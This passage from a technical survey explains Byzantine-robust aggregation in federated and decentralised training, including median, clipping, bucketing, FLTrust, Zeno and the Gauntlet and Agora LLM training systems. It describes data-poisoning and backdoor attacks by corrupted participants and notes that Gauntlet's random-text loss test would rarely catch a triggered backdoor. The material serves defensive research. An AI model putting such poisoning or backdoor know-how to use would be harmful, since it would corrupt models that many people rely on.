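| Trimmed mean | (1, 1) | 0.09 | 6f/(n−2f) · (1 + f/(n−2f)) | 0.84 |
| Centred clipping (τ = 2, repeated) | (1.10, 1.10) | 0.18 | 4δ/(1 − 2√(δ(1−δ))), with δ = f/n | 1.0 |

No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.125 when 10% of the learners are corrupted. For the trimmed mean and centred clipping, κ falls to zero as the corrupted share does. For the two medians and Krum, κ stays at 4 or more, because their output can differ from the mean of heterogeneous vectors even when every learner is honest.

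In *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) proved a better value of κ, 2f/(n − 3f), for a rule closely related to centred clipping. When 10% of contributors are corrupted, this κ is 0.29, a little more than twice the minimum.

The bias that Wang and colleagues found in centred clipping looks less serious on this measure. By their formula, when few enough learners are corrupted and all of them pull in the same direction, the squared error is exactly f/(n − 2f) times the honest spread, which is the smallest error any rule can guarantee. Their alternative does better when the corrupted vectors are far away, but it counts a corrupted vector just inside the radius in full.

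### From a robust rule to a trained model

In robust gradient descent, the server replaces the average gradient with the output R of the aggregation rule. Let g be the true gradient of the average honest loss L_H. If the step size γ is at most 1/L, where L is the largest curvature of that loss, one step satisfies

L_H(θ − γR) ≤ L_H(θ) − (γ/2)‖g‖² + (γ/2)‖R − g‖².

The second term is the progress an exact gradient would guarantee, and the third is the damage done by the rule's error. If the rule is (f, κ)-robust and the learners satisfy (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, then

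‖R − g‖² ≤ κG² + κB²‖g‖².

Together, the two inequalities imply that if κB² < 1, the honest loss falls in every round where ‖g‖² exceeds κG²/(1 − κB²). Below that level, the rule's error can cancel the progress, so training may stall. In the five-vector example, if the spread stayed at 1.375 in every round, with B = 0 and the best possible κ of 1/3, training could stall once ‖g‖² fell to about 0.46.

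Gaucher and colleagues point out that this is an existing problem in optimisation, gradient descent with inexact gradients, where the error has a fixed part and a part proportional to the true gradient. Existing results for that problem therefore apply directly. If the honest loss is strongly convex with smallest curvature μ, its distance from its minimum after K rounds is at most

(1 − γμ(1 − κB²))^K × (the distance at the start) + κG²/(μ(1 − κB²)).

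The first term shrinks with every round, and the second is an error floor that more training can't remove.

Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the usual guarantee for them concerns the size of the gradient. Allouah and colleagues proved for B = 0 that after T rounds the server can return a model with

‖∇L_H‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L(L_H(θ₀) − L*)/T,

where θ₀ is the starting point and L* is the lowest value of the honest loss. The server chooses the model at which the aggregated gradient was shortest. A small gradient means that training has nearly levelled off, which can also happen at a poor model.

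If G = 0, the fixed part of the error vanishes for every rule with a finite κ, provided that κB² < 1. A large κ is therefore harmful unless honest learners all send the same exact gradients. The condition κB² < 1 also limits how many corrupted learners the guarantee can cover. The formula for B² gave about 49 for the two straight lines fitted to y = x². For a larger group that is equally heterogeneous, the guarantee requires f/(n − 2f) < 1/49 even with the best possible rule, so fewer than one learner in 51 may be corrupted. Measuring x from 1.5 instead of 0 lowers B² to about 3.3 and raises the limit to roughly one in five.

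### Why momentum helps against noise

A robust rule's error can grow with the total spread of the honest gradients, so a corrupted learner can do more damage when small batches add sampling noise, just as it can when the honest learners' data differ.

With local momentum, each learner sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. Ruan and colleagues use the update

mᵢ ← βmᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ,

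where gᵢ is the new batch gradient and β lies between 0 and 1. If the noise is independent from round to round, the running average has (1 − β)/(1 + β) times the variance of a single gradient. For β = 0.9 this is 1/19. The underlying gradient changes only gradually when steps are small, so averaging removes much more noise than signal.

Ruan and colleagues' error floor is proportional to κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²) without momentum and κG²/(1 − κB²) with it, where σ² bounds the variance of the noise. They also prove that neither floor can be improved for these algorithms. With κ = 0.1, G² = 1, σ² = 10 and B = 0, momentum lowers the floor from 1.1 to 0.1, up to a constant factor. The part due to heterogeneity remains because a learner whose data differ from the others' sends gradients that differ from theirs in every round, and averaging over time preserves that difference.

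The learners have to apply this momentum before the server aggregates their updates. Hsu and colleagues' server momentum smooths the combined updates after the noise has already affected the rule's output.

### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Robust rules can do harm even when nobody is corrupted. Suppose an odd number of learners each send −1 or +1, and slightly more than half send −1. The mean is close to 0, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return −1. Karimireddy and colleagues found the same problem in an MNIST experiment with 20 honest learners. Uneven data hardly affected plain averaging or centred clipping, which reached 98.78% accuracy, but Krum reached only 89.90%, the geometric median 82.60% and the coordinate-wise median 80.36%. When every learner had similar data, all of these rules reached at least 97.7%. The researchers explain that models trained with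 the weaker rules learned only the two or three most common classes.

Bucketing makes the contributions more alike before the server applies a robust rule. The server shuffles the n vectors, divides them into buckets of s, averages each bucket and applies the rule to the averages. Suppose 100 learners are evenly split between −1 and +1. The average of a random bucket of ten is typically within about 0.3 of zero, so the median of the bucket averages is also near zero.

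Averaging inputs in buckets of s divides the expected squared differences between honest inputs by s, but it can also multiply the corrupted share by s, because one corrupted learner spoils its whole bucket. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore choose the largest s that the aggregation rule can tolerate, which is the rule's maximum corrupted share divided by the actual share, rounded down. For a median with a maximum of one half, s is 2 when 20% of learners are corrupted. If the server expects no corruption, it can put everyone in one bucket, which gives the plain average. Bucketing adds negligible computation.

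The guarantee for bucketing holds on average over the random shuffle, but a single shuffle can give a bad result. In the five-vector example with s = 2, the median of the bucket averages ranges from (0.5, 0.5) to (2, 2), depending on which vectors share a bucket. Allouah and colleagues criticise bucketing for this weak worst-case behaviour and propose nearest-neighbour mixing, which is deterministic.

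1. For each contribution, the server finds the n − f nearest vectors, counting the contribution itself.
2. It replaces the contribution with their average.
3. It applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the n averages.

In the example, n − f is 4. Each honest vector's four nearest vectors, counting itself, are the four honest ones, so their average, (0.75, 0.75), replaces each of them. The corrupted vector's four nearest are itself, (2, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their average is (3.25, 3.25). The median of the five averages is (0.75, 0.75), which is exactly the mean of the honest vectors.

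The procedure works less well when the corrupted vector is close to the honest majority. If it is (−0.5, −0.5) instead of (10, 10), it replaces (2, 2) among the neighbours of the three honest vectors near the origin. The honest learner with unusual data then loses most of its influence to a corrupted learner that looks typical. Mixing followed by the median gives (0.125, 0.125), which is closer to the honest mean than the median's (0, 0) but still far from it.

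Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing lowers κ to the order of f/n, the best possible order, for any rule whose own κ stays bounded. According to Wang and colleagues, however, because of constant factors, mixing improves the proven guarantee only if the corrupted share is below κ/(8 + 9κ), where κ is the original rule's value. For the median, this threshold is roughly 9%. Mixing may still help in practice above that share, but this analysis doesn't prove it. The server also needs the value of f and must compute the distance between every pair of vectors, so computation grows with n², as it does for Krum.

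### The price of robustness when everyone is honest

Another objection to robust rules is that they waste information in ordinary operation, when there may be no corruption at all. This concerns statistical efficiency, which measures how precise an estimate is for a given amount of data. Yin and colleagues studied it for learners that draw their data from the same distribution. If each of n learners holds N examples, no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of

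(1/√N) · (f/n + 1/√n)

for strongly convex problems. With 100 learners, 10,000 examples each and 10 of the learners corrupted, this is 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.002, twice the error without corruption. Adding learners helps only until 1/√n is small compared with the corrupted share f/n. Beyond that point each learner needs more data.

Robust gradient descent with the trimmed mean reaches this rate. The median has an additional error of order 1/N, because the median of skewed estimates differs from their mean, but this error is small when each learner has many examples. By this measure, robust methods lose almost no accuracy when f = 0. But the measure ignores constant factors, and the objection is about one. For estimates with normally distributed errors, the variance of the median is about 1.57 times that of the mean, so the median needs about 157 honest learners to match the precision of plain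 averaging with 100.

*On Robust Aggregation for Distributed Data* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that avoids most of this loss when learners communicate only once. Each learner computes its own estimate, such as a least-squares fit, and sends it to a central processor with an estimate of its variance.

1. It takes a spatial median of the variance estimates, so that a few false ones can't distort the result.
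2. It uses this to rescale the learners' estimates, so that every coordinate has roughly unit variance and is uncorrelated with the others.
3. It looks for the value at which the weighted differences from all the estimates add up to zero, after limiting each difference to the range from −c to c.

With no limit, the result is the weighted average. With a limit of c = 1.345, the method has 95.0% of the average's efficiency, so it needs 105 learners to match the precision of the average with 100. With c = 1.5 it has 96.4%, compared with 63.7% for the median. If the five example vectors are finished estimates that already have unit variance and equal weight, c = 1.345 gives (1.09, 1.09). That is slightly further from the honest mean than the median's (1, 1), which is consistent with the efficiency figures because they describe average performance over many uncontaminated samples.

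Li and colleagues prove that their method is as accurate as pooling all the data, apart from the small loss of efficiency, as long as the number of contaminated estimates is small compared with √n, where n is the number of learners. Each contaminated estimate can shift the combined result by about c/n times a single learner's standard error. The combined result's standard error is about 1/√n times a single learner's, so the total shift is negligible only if far fewer than √n estimates are contaminated. With 10,000 learners, that means far fewer than 100.

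The proof also assumes that all learners draw from the same distribution. For the two lines fitted to different parts of y = x², no method of limiting differences between the finished estimates can recover the line 3x − 1 that the pooled data would give. Yin and colleagues' one-round method, which takes the median of the finished models, has the same limitation, though it matches the error rate of their repeated median method on quadratic losses.

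For training over many rounds, Vlaski and colleagues propose an estimator that is as robust as the median and nearly as efficient as the mean. It is an M-estimator, a type of estimator that chooses the value v minimising the sum of penalties ρ(xᵢ − v) over the contributions xᵢ. A squared penalty gives the mean and an absolute penalty gives the median. Every M-estimator can also be written as a weighted average in which a contribution at distance y from v has weight ρ′(y)/y, so the choice of penalty determines how quickly the weights fall with distance.

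The procedure, called MM-estimation, first uses the median and the median absolute deviation to get a robust centre and scale for each parameter. It then starts from that centre and repeatedly computes a weighted average with Tukey's biweight function, which gives nearly full weight to values near the centre and none to values beyond a cut-off.

In the example, the first coordinates have median 1 and median absolute deviation 1, so the cut-off is about 6.9 with the usual settings. The corrupted value, 10, gets no weight, and the four honest values get weights above 0.93. The result is about 0.74 in both coordinates, close to the honest mean of 0.75. Such estimators can tolerate corruption in almost half of the contributions.

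Vlaski and colleagues tested the procedure with 32 learners that each estimated the same ten parameters. It performed as well as averaging when every learner was honest, and it kept working when some learners added a large constant to their updates. The proof is weaker evidence than the simulation because it assumes what the estimator is supposed to achieve, which is that honest contributions get almost equal weights and corrupted ones get almost none.

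This answers the objection for learners with similar data, where honest contributions cluster around one value. It doesn't help in the −1 and +1 example, where more than half the values are identical. The median absolute deviation is then 0, so the cut-off is also 0 and the estimate stays at the majority value. Learners with different data need a rule that keeps unusual contributions as well as one that uses similar contributions efficiently.

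Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, address the second need. They argue that existing methods can leave rare labels underrepresented by giving equal weight to all the learners they keep, but M-estimators do not weight learners equally. Their method learns the weights together with the model, caps each weight and sets at least a fixed number of them to zero. Each training step takes two exchanges with the learners, one for gradients and one for losses at a trial model. Because the method minimises the weighted sum of losses, it tends to favour learners with low losses, which may disadvantage an honest learner with difficult data.

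### Many parameters

Small errors in single parameters add up in a large model. If a corrupted group can shift each coordinate of the median by 0.01, the median can move a distance of 0.1 with 100 parameters and 10 with a million. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out that the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median can have an error that grows with √d, where d is the number of parameters, even if the variance of the honest gradients is bounded in every direction.

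This growth is easy to miss in the definition of (f, κ)-robustness. The values of κ in the table don't depend on d, but they multiply a spread that is summed over all coordinates. If every coordinate has a variance of 1, the spread is d.

Zhu and colleagues replace these rules with methods from high-dimensional statistics. One method, filtering, looks for directions with suspiciously large variation among the contributions and removes or down-weights the contributions that cause it. Many small shifts that look harmless in each coordinate can add up to a large shift in such a direction. Filtering removes the factor √d from the error caused by corruption and still tolerates corruption of up to half the learners.

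The amount of computation it requires is a serious obstacle. In the basic form, this grows with n²d³, and for a model with a million parameters, d³ is 10¹⁸. Zhu and colleagues note that faster versions require computation nearly proportional to nd, about the same as for the median.

### The best rates now known

Recent analyses separate the error that corruption makes unavoidable from the error that more computation can remove. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, studied both for smooth losses, under the assumption that B = 0. The unavoidable part is a gradient of size proportional to √κ · G. To bring the removable part down to ε on a non-convex loss, each learner has to compute a number of batch gradients of the order of

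LΔ · (κσ²/ε⁴ + σ²/((n − f)ε⁴) + 1/ε²),

where Δ is the distance of the starting loss from its minimum. They prove that no method of this kind needs fewer, and give one that needs no more, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. It combines robust aggregation with variance reduction, which uses earlier gradients to cancel sampling noise. For strongly convex losses, their upper and lower bounds still differ by factors that depend on the condition number L/μ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest.

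Corruption also limits the benefit of working together, because adding honest learners reduces the formula's second term but leaves the first unchanged. With 100 learners, 10 of them corrupted, and the best possible κ of 0.125, the two noise terms are proportional to 0.125 and 0.011. Ignoring constants, the 90 honest learners together reduce the work caused by noise by a factor of about seven compared with one honest learner training alone. Without corruption, 90 learners would reduce it by a factor of 90.

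Gaucher and colleagues worked on reducing the number of communication rounds. On a strongly convex loss, plain gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to the condition number L/μ, which is often large. Accelerated methods, which use earlier steps to choose the next one, need a number proportional to the square root of L/μ. For a condition number of 10,000, this reduces the rounds from thousands to hundreds. Their accelerated method reaches the same order of final error as robust gradient descent. Earlier methods achieved this only under narrower conditions.

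Acceleration is more sensitive to the part of the error that is proportional to the gradient. Robust gradient descent works as long as κB² is below 1, but the accelerated method requires κB² to be below about √(μ/L), which is 0.01 here. Earlier accelerated methods required 0.0001 or less under the same definition of error. In the worst case, B² is about as large as the condition number, so, ignoring constants, the guarantee for gradient descent covers one corrupted learner in 10,000 and the guarantee for the accelerated method covers one in a million. When the learners' data are more similar, B² is much smaller and both methods can tolerate far more corruption.

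## The case for testing contributions against trusted data

Distance-based rules such as the median lose their guarantees once half of the learners are corrupted, because the corrupted contributions may then look like the normal ones. A server that has some clean data of its own can instead test whether each contribution improves a model on that data. It can then use an update that helps, even if no other learner sent anything similar.

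### Agreement with a trusted update

In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) have the server train on a small trusted dataset while the learners train on their own data. Each round of their rule works as follows.

1. As in federated averaging, each learner trains from the current shared parameters. It returns its update gᵢ, the change in those parameters. The server does the same with its trusted data and gets an update g₀.
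2. For each learner, the server computes the cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀. It is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed.
3. The learner's trust score is this cosine, or zero if the cosine is negative.
4. The server rescales every gᵢ to the length of g₀.
5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score, and moves the model in that direction.

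Suppose the trusted update is (3, 4), two honest learners send (3, 0) and (0, 2), and three corrupted learners each send (−30, −40). The honest learners get scores of 0.6 and 0.8, and the corrupted learners get zero. After rescaling, the honest updates are (5, 0) and (0, 5), and their score-weighted average is about (2.1, 2.9). The coordinate-wise median of the five submitted updates would be (−30, −40).

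FLTrust judges contributions against the trusted update but leaves that update out of the average. In a test on handwritten digits, Cao and colleagues found that including it raised the error rate from 5% to 7% without an attack, and from 6% to 94% under an attack designed against FLTrust. When contributions were not rescaled, corrupted learners also raised the error rate to 94% by multiplying their updates by 100.

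### Change in loss

Zeno, which Cong Xie, Oluwasanmi Koyejo and Indranil Gupta proposed in 2018, measures the effect on the loss directly. The server draws a small batch of trusted data, computes the loss L₀ on it, and gives the gradient gᵢ from learner i the score

L₀(θ) − L₀(θ − γgᵢ) − ρ‖gᵢ‖².

The first two terms are the reduction in loss if the server applied this gradient alone, with step size γ. The last term penalizes long gradients, with strength ρ. The server discards the b gradients with the lowest scores and averages the rest, so b must be at least the number of corrupted learners.

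For example, suppose the model is a single guess θ = 0, the trusted observations all equal 10, and the loss is half the squared difference. The loss starts at 50. With a step size of 0.1, an honest gradient of −9 moves the guess to 0.9 and lowers the loss by 8.6, while a corrupted gradient of 10 moves it to −1 and raises the loss by 10.5. A gradient of −100 would move the guess to 10 and lower the loss to zero. With ρ = 0.001 its penalty is only 10, so it gets by far the best score, although a distance-based rule would probably treat it as an outlier.

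The rule that Shestakov and colleagues tested on uneven data uses the score

⟨∇L₀(θ), gᵢ⟩ − (Lγ/2)‖gᵢ‖²,

where L is the largest curvature of the trusted loss. Multiplied by γ, this is the smallest reduction in loss that the gradient can produce, so the server gets a cautious version of Zeno's score without having to evaluate the loss again for every learner.

Researchers can also use a reference set to judge whole data sources. In *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019), Nikola Konstantinov and Christoph Lampert estimate how much a model's loss on a source's data could differ from its loss on the reference data. They then give sources with a large gap less weight throughout training.

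### Why a corrupted majority need not win

FLTrust only counts updates that have a positive cosine with the trusted update, so their average does too. The average is also never longer than the trusted update. Adding corrupted learners doesn't change this, but it can slow training. If one honest learner has a cosine of 0.5 and 100 corrupted learners send the same update with a cosine of 0.05, the corrupted group has ten times the honest learner's weight. The step in the trusted direction then falls from 50% of the trusted update's length to about 9%.

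Shestakov and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds as long as at least one learner is honest. They assume that the squared distance between the trusted gradient and the honest average gradient is at most η₀ + η₁‖∇L_H‖², with η₁ below 1. If the learners send uncompressed gradients and the weights depend only on the current scores, the average of ‖∇L_H‖² over T rounds is at most

4nΔ/((n − f)γ(1 − η₁)T) + (2η₀ + 2γLG²)/(1 − η₁),

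where Δ is the distance of the trusted loss from its minimum at the start. Corrupted learners affect only the first term. If nine learners in ten are corrupted, this term is ten times as large, and ten times as many rounds make up for it. Smaller steps reduce the part with G², but only more representative trusted data can reduce η₀.

Training on the trusted data alone has an equally good guarantee, because the assumption implies that ‖∇L_H‖² is at most η₀/(1 − η₁) wherever the trusted gradient is zero. The theory therefore bounds the harm from corrupted learners but doesn't show that the honest ones help.

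Cao and colleagues also give a bound that allows any number of corrupted learners, assuming strongly convex losses and trusted data from the same distribution as the learners' data. The formula as printed cannot hold for very small steps, because it implies that the distance to the best model shrinks by a fixed factor every round regardless of step size, when a tiny step hardly moves the model. The case for FLTrust therefore depends mostly on experiments.

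### Experiments with corrupted learners

In one of these experiments, Cao and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 100 learners, 20 of them corrupted, and 100 trusted images. The data were divided moderately unevenly among the learners. Without an attack, the error rate was 16% for the plain average, 18% for FLTrust and 25% for the coordinate-wise median. Under an attack optimised against the median and the trimmed mean, the error rate rose to 81% for the average and 75% for the median, but only to 20% for FLTrust. FLTrust's error was also 20% under an attack optimised against it by attackers who knew every update, including the server's. On evenly divided handwritten digits, its error stayed at 4% even when 60% of the learners were corrupted.

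The learners' contributions helped. On digit images divided unevenly among the learners, FLTrust had an error rate of 5%, compared with 21% for a model trained only on the 100 trusted images.

Results from Shestakov and colleagues are much less favourable to FLTrust and Zeno. They trained a larger network on CIFAR-10, with the data divided evenly among ten learners. The table shows the best test accuracy in per cent, and its column headings give the share of learners that were corrupted. Random guessing would score 10%.

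| Rule | No attack | Wrong labels (60%) | Reversed gradients (60%) | Random vectors (40%) | Small shift from honest mean (60%) | Reversed honest mean (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 91.7 | 27.6 | 33.1 | 13.2 | 14.5 | 10.0 |
| Centred clipping with bucketing | 84.0 | 89.7 | 89.1 | 13.4 | 14.3 | 10.0 |
| FLTrust | 76.7 | 70.4 | 59.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Zeno | 91.9 | 36.1 | 85.9 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 12.4 |
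| Rule of Shestakov and colleagues | 91.0 | 86.2 | 87.8 | 62.0 | 53.9 | 82.7 |

Using trusted data did not always succeed here, and centred clipping sometimes worked well beyond the range its guarantee covers. FLTrust's failure against random vectors is odd because a random vector with millions of coordinates is almost perpendicular to the trusted update and should get hardly any weight. The comparison comes from a paper proposing a competing rule, so the paper's implementation or tuning of FLTrust may have contributed to the failure.

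### How Gauntlet scores strangers

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system that applies a loss test to language-model training. Anyone may join without approval and use any hardware. The system runs on the Bittensor blockchain and pays participants, called peers, in tokens. A machine called the validator determines how much each peer earns and whose updates enter the model.

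1. The validator assigns every peer its own portion of a public text dataset. The peer trains on it, may add other data, and uploads a compressed update to storage that all participants can read.
2. The validator runs fast checks on many peers. An update must arrive within a set time window and have the right format. The peer also sends two parameter values from each block of its model, which show how many steps its copy has drifted from the validator's. More than three steps counts as a failure.
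3. For a small random group of peers, the validator measures the loss on random text before and after applying each peer's update alone. It uses a smaller step than in training, because large steps made the rankings inconsistent.
4. It ranks the group by the reduction in loss and updates each peer's persistent rating with OpenSkill, a system designed for rating players in games.
5. It repeats the loss test on the peer's assigned text. A running score μ moves towards 1 if the update helped more on the assigned text than on random text, and towards −1 if it helped less.
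6. The peer's overall score is μ times its rating. The validator gives equal weight to the updates of the highest-scoring peers and leaves out the rest.

The persistent rating is needed because the reduction in loss varies a lot between rounds, even for a peer that always behaves the same way. The ranking within a round is more stable. In simulations, a peer that trained on twice as much text reliably got a higher rating than a standard peer.

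Step 5 defends against copying. Suppose an honest peer's update reduces the loss by 0.006 on its assigned text and by 0.004 on random text. If another peer uploads a copy, the reduction on random text is still 0.004, but the copier was assigned different text, so the reduction there is also about 0.004. The copier's μ therefore stays close to zero, and so does its overall score, however good the copied update is. Each failed fast check also multiplies μ by 0.75, so four failures in a row reduce a μ of 0.8 to about 0.25.

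Each peer is paid in proportion to the square of the difference between its score and the lowest score. If two peers score 2 and 1 points above the lowest, the first is paid four times as much as the second. This encourages an owner of ten graphics processors to run one strong peer instead of ten weak ones.

The loss test doesn't cover every update. In each round of the first large run, the validators could test five peers, while 15 updates entered the model. If the validator picks five of 25 active peers at random, a given peer has about an 11% chance of going untested for ten rounds in a row. A peer could earn a high rating honestly and then send a harmful update. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that one bad update can do damage before the system reacts. They therefore rescale all updates to equal length before averaging them, and then use only the sign of each coordinate of the average.

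### The two Gauntlet runs

In May 2025, Lidin and colleagues reported a run that trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. It scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings. A model they trained conventionally for the same number of steps got the same score. The comparison isn't exact, because peers could process extra text and nobody could measure how much they used.

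The report contains little evidence about attacks. Besides the peer with extra text, the simulations included a peer that fell three rounds behind, and its rating dropped quickly. None of the simulated peers tried to damage the model. The researchers write that rescaling greatly reduced the influence of Byzantine peers in practice, but they don't give the number of such peers or any measure of their effect.

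*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) used Gauntlet for a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Each peer needed at least eight data-centre processors and took 30 local steps between exchanges. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of LLaMA-2-70B, an older model of similar size that Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, it scored 80.6%, below LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%.

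In this run, the system scaled updates relative to their median length and then averaged them. If 20 updates all have the same length, replacing one of them can move the average by at most a tenth of that length. Scaling doesn't limit the direction of an update, so the system still relies on the loss test to defend against harmful directions.

An average of 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of these updates entered the model. The difference is not a count of attackers, because the organisers deliberately kept more peers active than they needed and accepted at most 20 updates per round. The report also doesn't divide the rejected updates into poor work, faults and suspected copying.

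The token payments gave participants a reason to cheat for profit, so the runs tested whether Gauntlet could keep training going among self-interested strangers, but not whether it could withstand a determined attacker willing to lose money to damage the model. Good benchmark scores wouldn't rule out such damage, because an attacker can plant a backdoor, which changes the model's answers only when the input contains a secret trigger. In a test by Cao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a backdoor worked on 96% of the triggered images when the server used the median, while the ordinary error rate stayed at 25%. FLTrust reduced the backdoor's success to 2%. Gauntlet's loss test uses random text, which would almost never contain the trigger.

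### Checking software at admission

Pluralis-8B, described in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), depends more on deciding who may join. The company Pluralis trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in May and June 2026, with 330 contributor nodes that mostly used consumer graphics cards. Pluralis split the model into seven consecutive stages. It ran the first and last itself, and each contributor held a copy of one of the five middle stages. Testing how one contributor's update affects the loss would therefore require the other six stages as well.

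Before a machine joins, a central service called the Authorizer can check its memory and connection speed, whether other machines can reach it, who owns it, and whether it runs an unmodified copy of the training software. It then issues a signed credential that other participants can verify without contacting the service. Credentials expire quickly, so the operator can remove a machine by refusing to renew its credential.

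Copies of the same stage average a rotating 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, weighted by the number of examples each has processed. Only machines run by Pluralis compute these averages, so an unreliable contributor can't interrupt the calculation but can still send false parameters.

Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that once a machine joins, the operator has no privileged way to confirm that it is doing its work. Some of the protection also depends on the contributor's own software. For example, a machine shuts itself down if it fails two of its last three averaging rounds, but an owner who managed to change the program after admission could remove this rule.

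The reported figures provide little evidence about malicious behaviour. Contributors made about 3.3 million requests to join, and the Authorizer rejected 99.98% of them. Of these rejections, 89% occurred because the run was full and another 10.5% because the request was malformed. The remaining category, under 0.5%, combines modified software with outdated software, unreachable machines and invalid access tokens. The researchers also switched off machines during averaging, and over 90% of the data still got through. This shows that the system tolerates lost machines, but not that it tolerates machines that send plausible but false parameters.

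### Small or biased trusted data

One objection to judging updates by trusted data is that a server with enough of it to judge them well wouldn't need the learners. The experiment with 100 trusted digits partly answers this, because those images were enough to recognise useful updates but not to train a good model. Labelling 100 images also takes little work.

That experiment drew its trusted images at random from the same pool as the learners' data, which a real server may not be able to do. Cao and colleagues mention that Google's employees typed on its phone keyboard to create trusted data for next-word prediction, but employees may write differently from other users. The paper also tests trusted sets with too many examples of one class, and concludes that FLTrust works as long as the trusted data don't differ too much from the overall data. A server that cannot see the learners' data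 cannot directly check how much the two differ.

FLTrust is especially vulnerable to biased trusted data because it rescales every update to the length of the trusted one. If the model fits the trusted data so well that the trusted update is zero, FLTrust scales all other updates to zero too, and training stops even if every learner is honest and still has a large loss.

The problem is much smaller for Gauntlet, which has a large public dataset and assigns the training text to peers. Peers therefore have similar data, and Lidin and colleagues rely on this when they rescale updates. Hospitals with private records couldn't use the system in this form, because the validator wouldn't have their data or be able to assign it.

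Loss tests also reward immediate improvement. Lidin and colleagues suggest that some peers may have tuned their settings to reduce the loss more in the current round. An update that helps immediately is not always the best one for the rest of training, but paying peers for the measured improvement gives them a reason to prefer such updates.

### Honest learners with unusual data

Testing against trusted data can also exclude the learners who have the most to add. In the example with two straight lines, the gradients of learners A and B point in exactly opposite directions at the best shared line. If the server's trusted data resemble A's, FLTrust gives B a score of zero there and moves the model towards A's line, even though B is honest and has half of all the data.

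In tests by Shestakov and colleagues, unevenly divided data also reduced accuracy more under attack. Without corrupted learners, their rule's accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower on the most uneven split than on evenly divided data. The gap was 12 points when 60% of the learners had wrong labels (74.2% versus 86.2%) and about 16 points in the attack by 70% of the learners (66.9% versus 82.7%).

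Defenders of the approach can reply that distance-based rules also discard unusual honest learners, and that a server with trusted data can reduce this problem. If the operator knows that some clinics treat a rare disease, it can add a few cases of that disease to the trusted set, and updates that help with those cases will score better. This works only for groups the operator knows about and can get clean examples from.

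### Trust in the validator

Every method in this group gives one party the power to decide what counts as a good update. Cao and colleagues assume that no attacker controls the server, and the Authorizer in Agora is likewise a single authority. A dishonest validator, or one with poisoned test data, could exclude honest learners and admit corrupted ones, even if only a small minority are corrupted.

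Bittensor addresses this by combining the scores of several validators, which deposit tokens that they can lose for dishonest or faulty work. In the version that Lidin and colleagues describe, however, only the validator with the largest deposit supplied the list of peers whose updates entered the model. They suggest that validators could share this task too in later versions. Because all participants can read the stored updates, others could repeat the loss tests and compare the results if the validator published which text it had used.

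## The case for keeping the average

Robust rules and tests against trusted data both leave out contributions, some of which come from honest learners with unusual data. Keeping every learner in the average instead makes sense when corrupted learners can do only limited damage and honest learners differ widely. In that case, a rule that excludes outliers may lose more by dropping honest learners than it gains by dropping corrupted ones.

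Suppose ten learners each send one number. Eight honest learners send 0 because their data contain no information about this parameter. The ninth is also honest and sends 9, because it alone has examples of a rare class. The mean of these nine values is 1. The tenth learner has wrong labels and sends −1, which lowers the mean of all ten to 0.8. The median is 0, and so is the trimmed mean, which drops the 9 along with the −1.

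If the tenth learner sends a lower number, the plain mean stays closer to 1 than the robust rules do until that number falls below −9. The case for the average therefore depends on a limit on what corrupted learners can send.

### How far wrong labels can move a gradient

In softmax regression, which gives each class a score and turns the scores into probabilities, wrong labels can change the gradient only by a limited amount. For one example with input a, the gradient for the parameters of class k is (pₖ − yₖ)a, where pₖ is the model's probability for class k, and yₖ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others.

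Suppose the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first class is correct. The gradient then consists of −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 times the input. If a poisoned learner labels the example as the third class, the multiples become 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9. The first multiple rises by 1 and the third falls by 1, so a wrong label moves the example's gradient by √2 times the length of the input, whatever the model's parameters are.

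For learning with a central server, Peng and colleagues compare two distances. A is the largest distance between a poisoned learner's gradient and the average honest gradient, and ξ is the largest distance between an honest learner's gradient and that same average. ξ therefore measures heterogeneity by the most unusual honest learner, whereas G is based on the average spread. When inputs have no negative entries, as with pixel values, both A and ξ are at most 2√K times the largest length of any learner's average input, where K is the number of classes.

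If each honest learner also has a class to itself, ξ cannot be small. With nine honest learners and ten classes, ξ is at least 0.8 times the length of the average input, and A is at most 6.3 times that length, so the proof allows A to be nearly eight times ξ. But in experiments with one class per learner, Peng and colleagues found that A and ξ were close. When learners had similar data, ξ was much smaller, so poisoned gradients stood out more.

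The limit on A holds only if both the inputs and the training procedure are ordinary. A learner that multiplied its pixel values by 1,000 could make its gradients up to 1,000 times longer, even if it otherwise followed the protocol.

### Error bounds with a central server

The honest learners' differences from their own average sum to zero, so the error of the plain mean comes only from the poisoned learners. If they make up a share δ = f/n of the total and each lies within A of the honest average, the error is at most δA. This bound holds even if most learners are poisoned, although δA may then be too large for the model to be useful.

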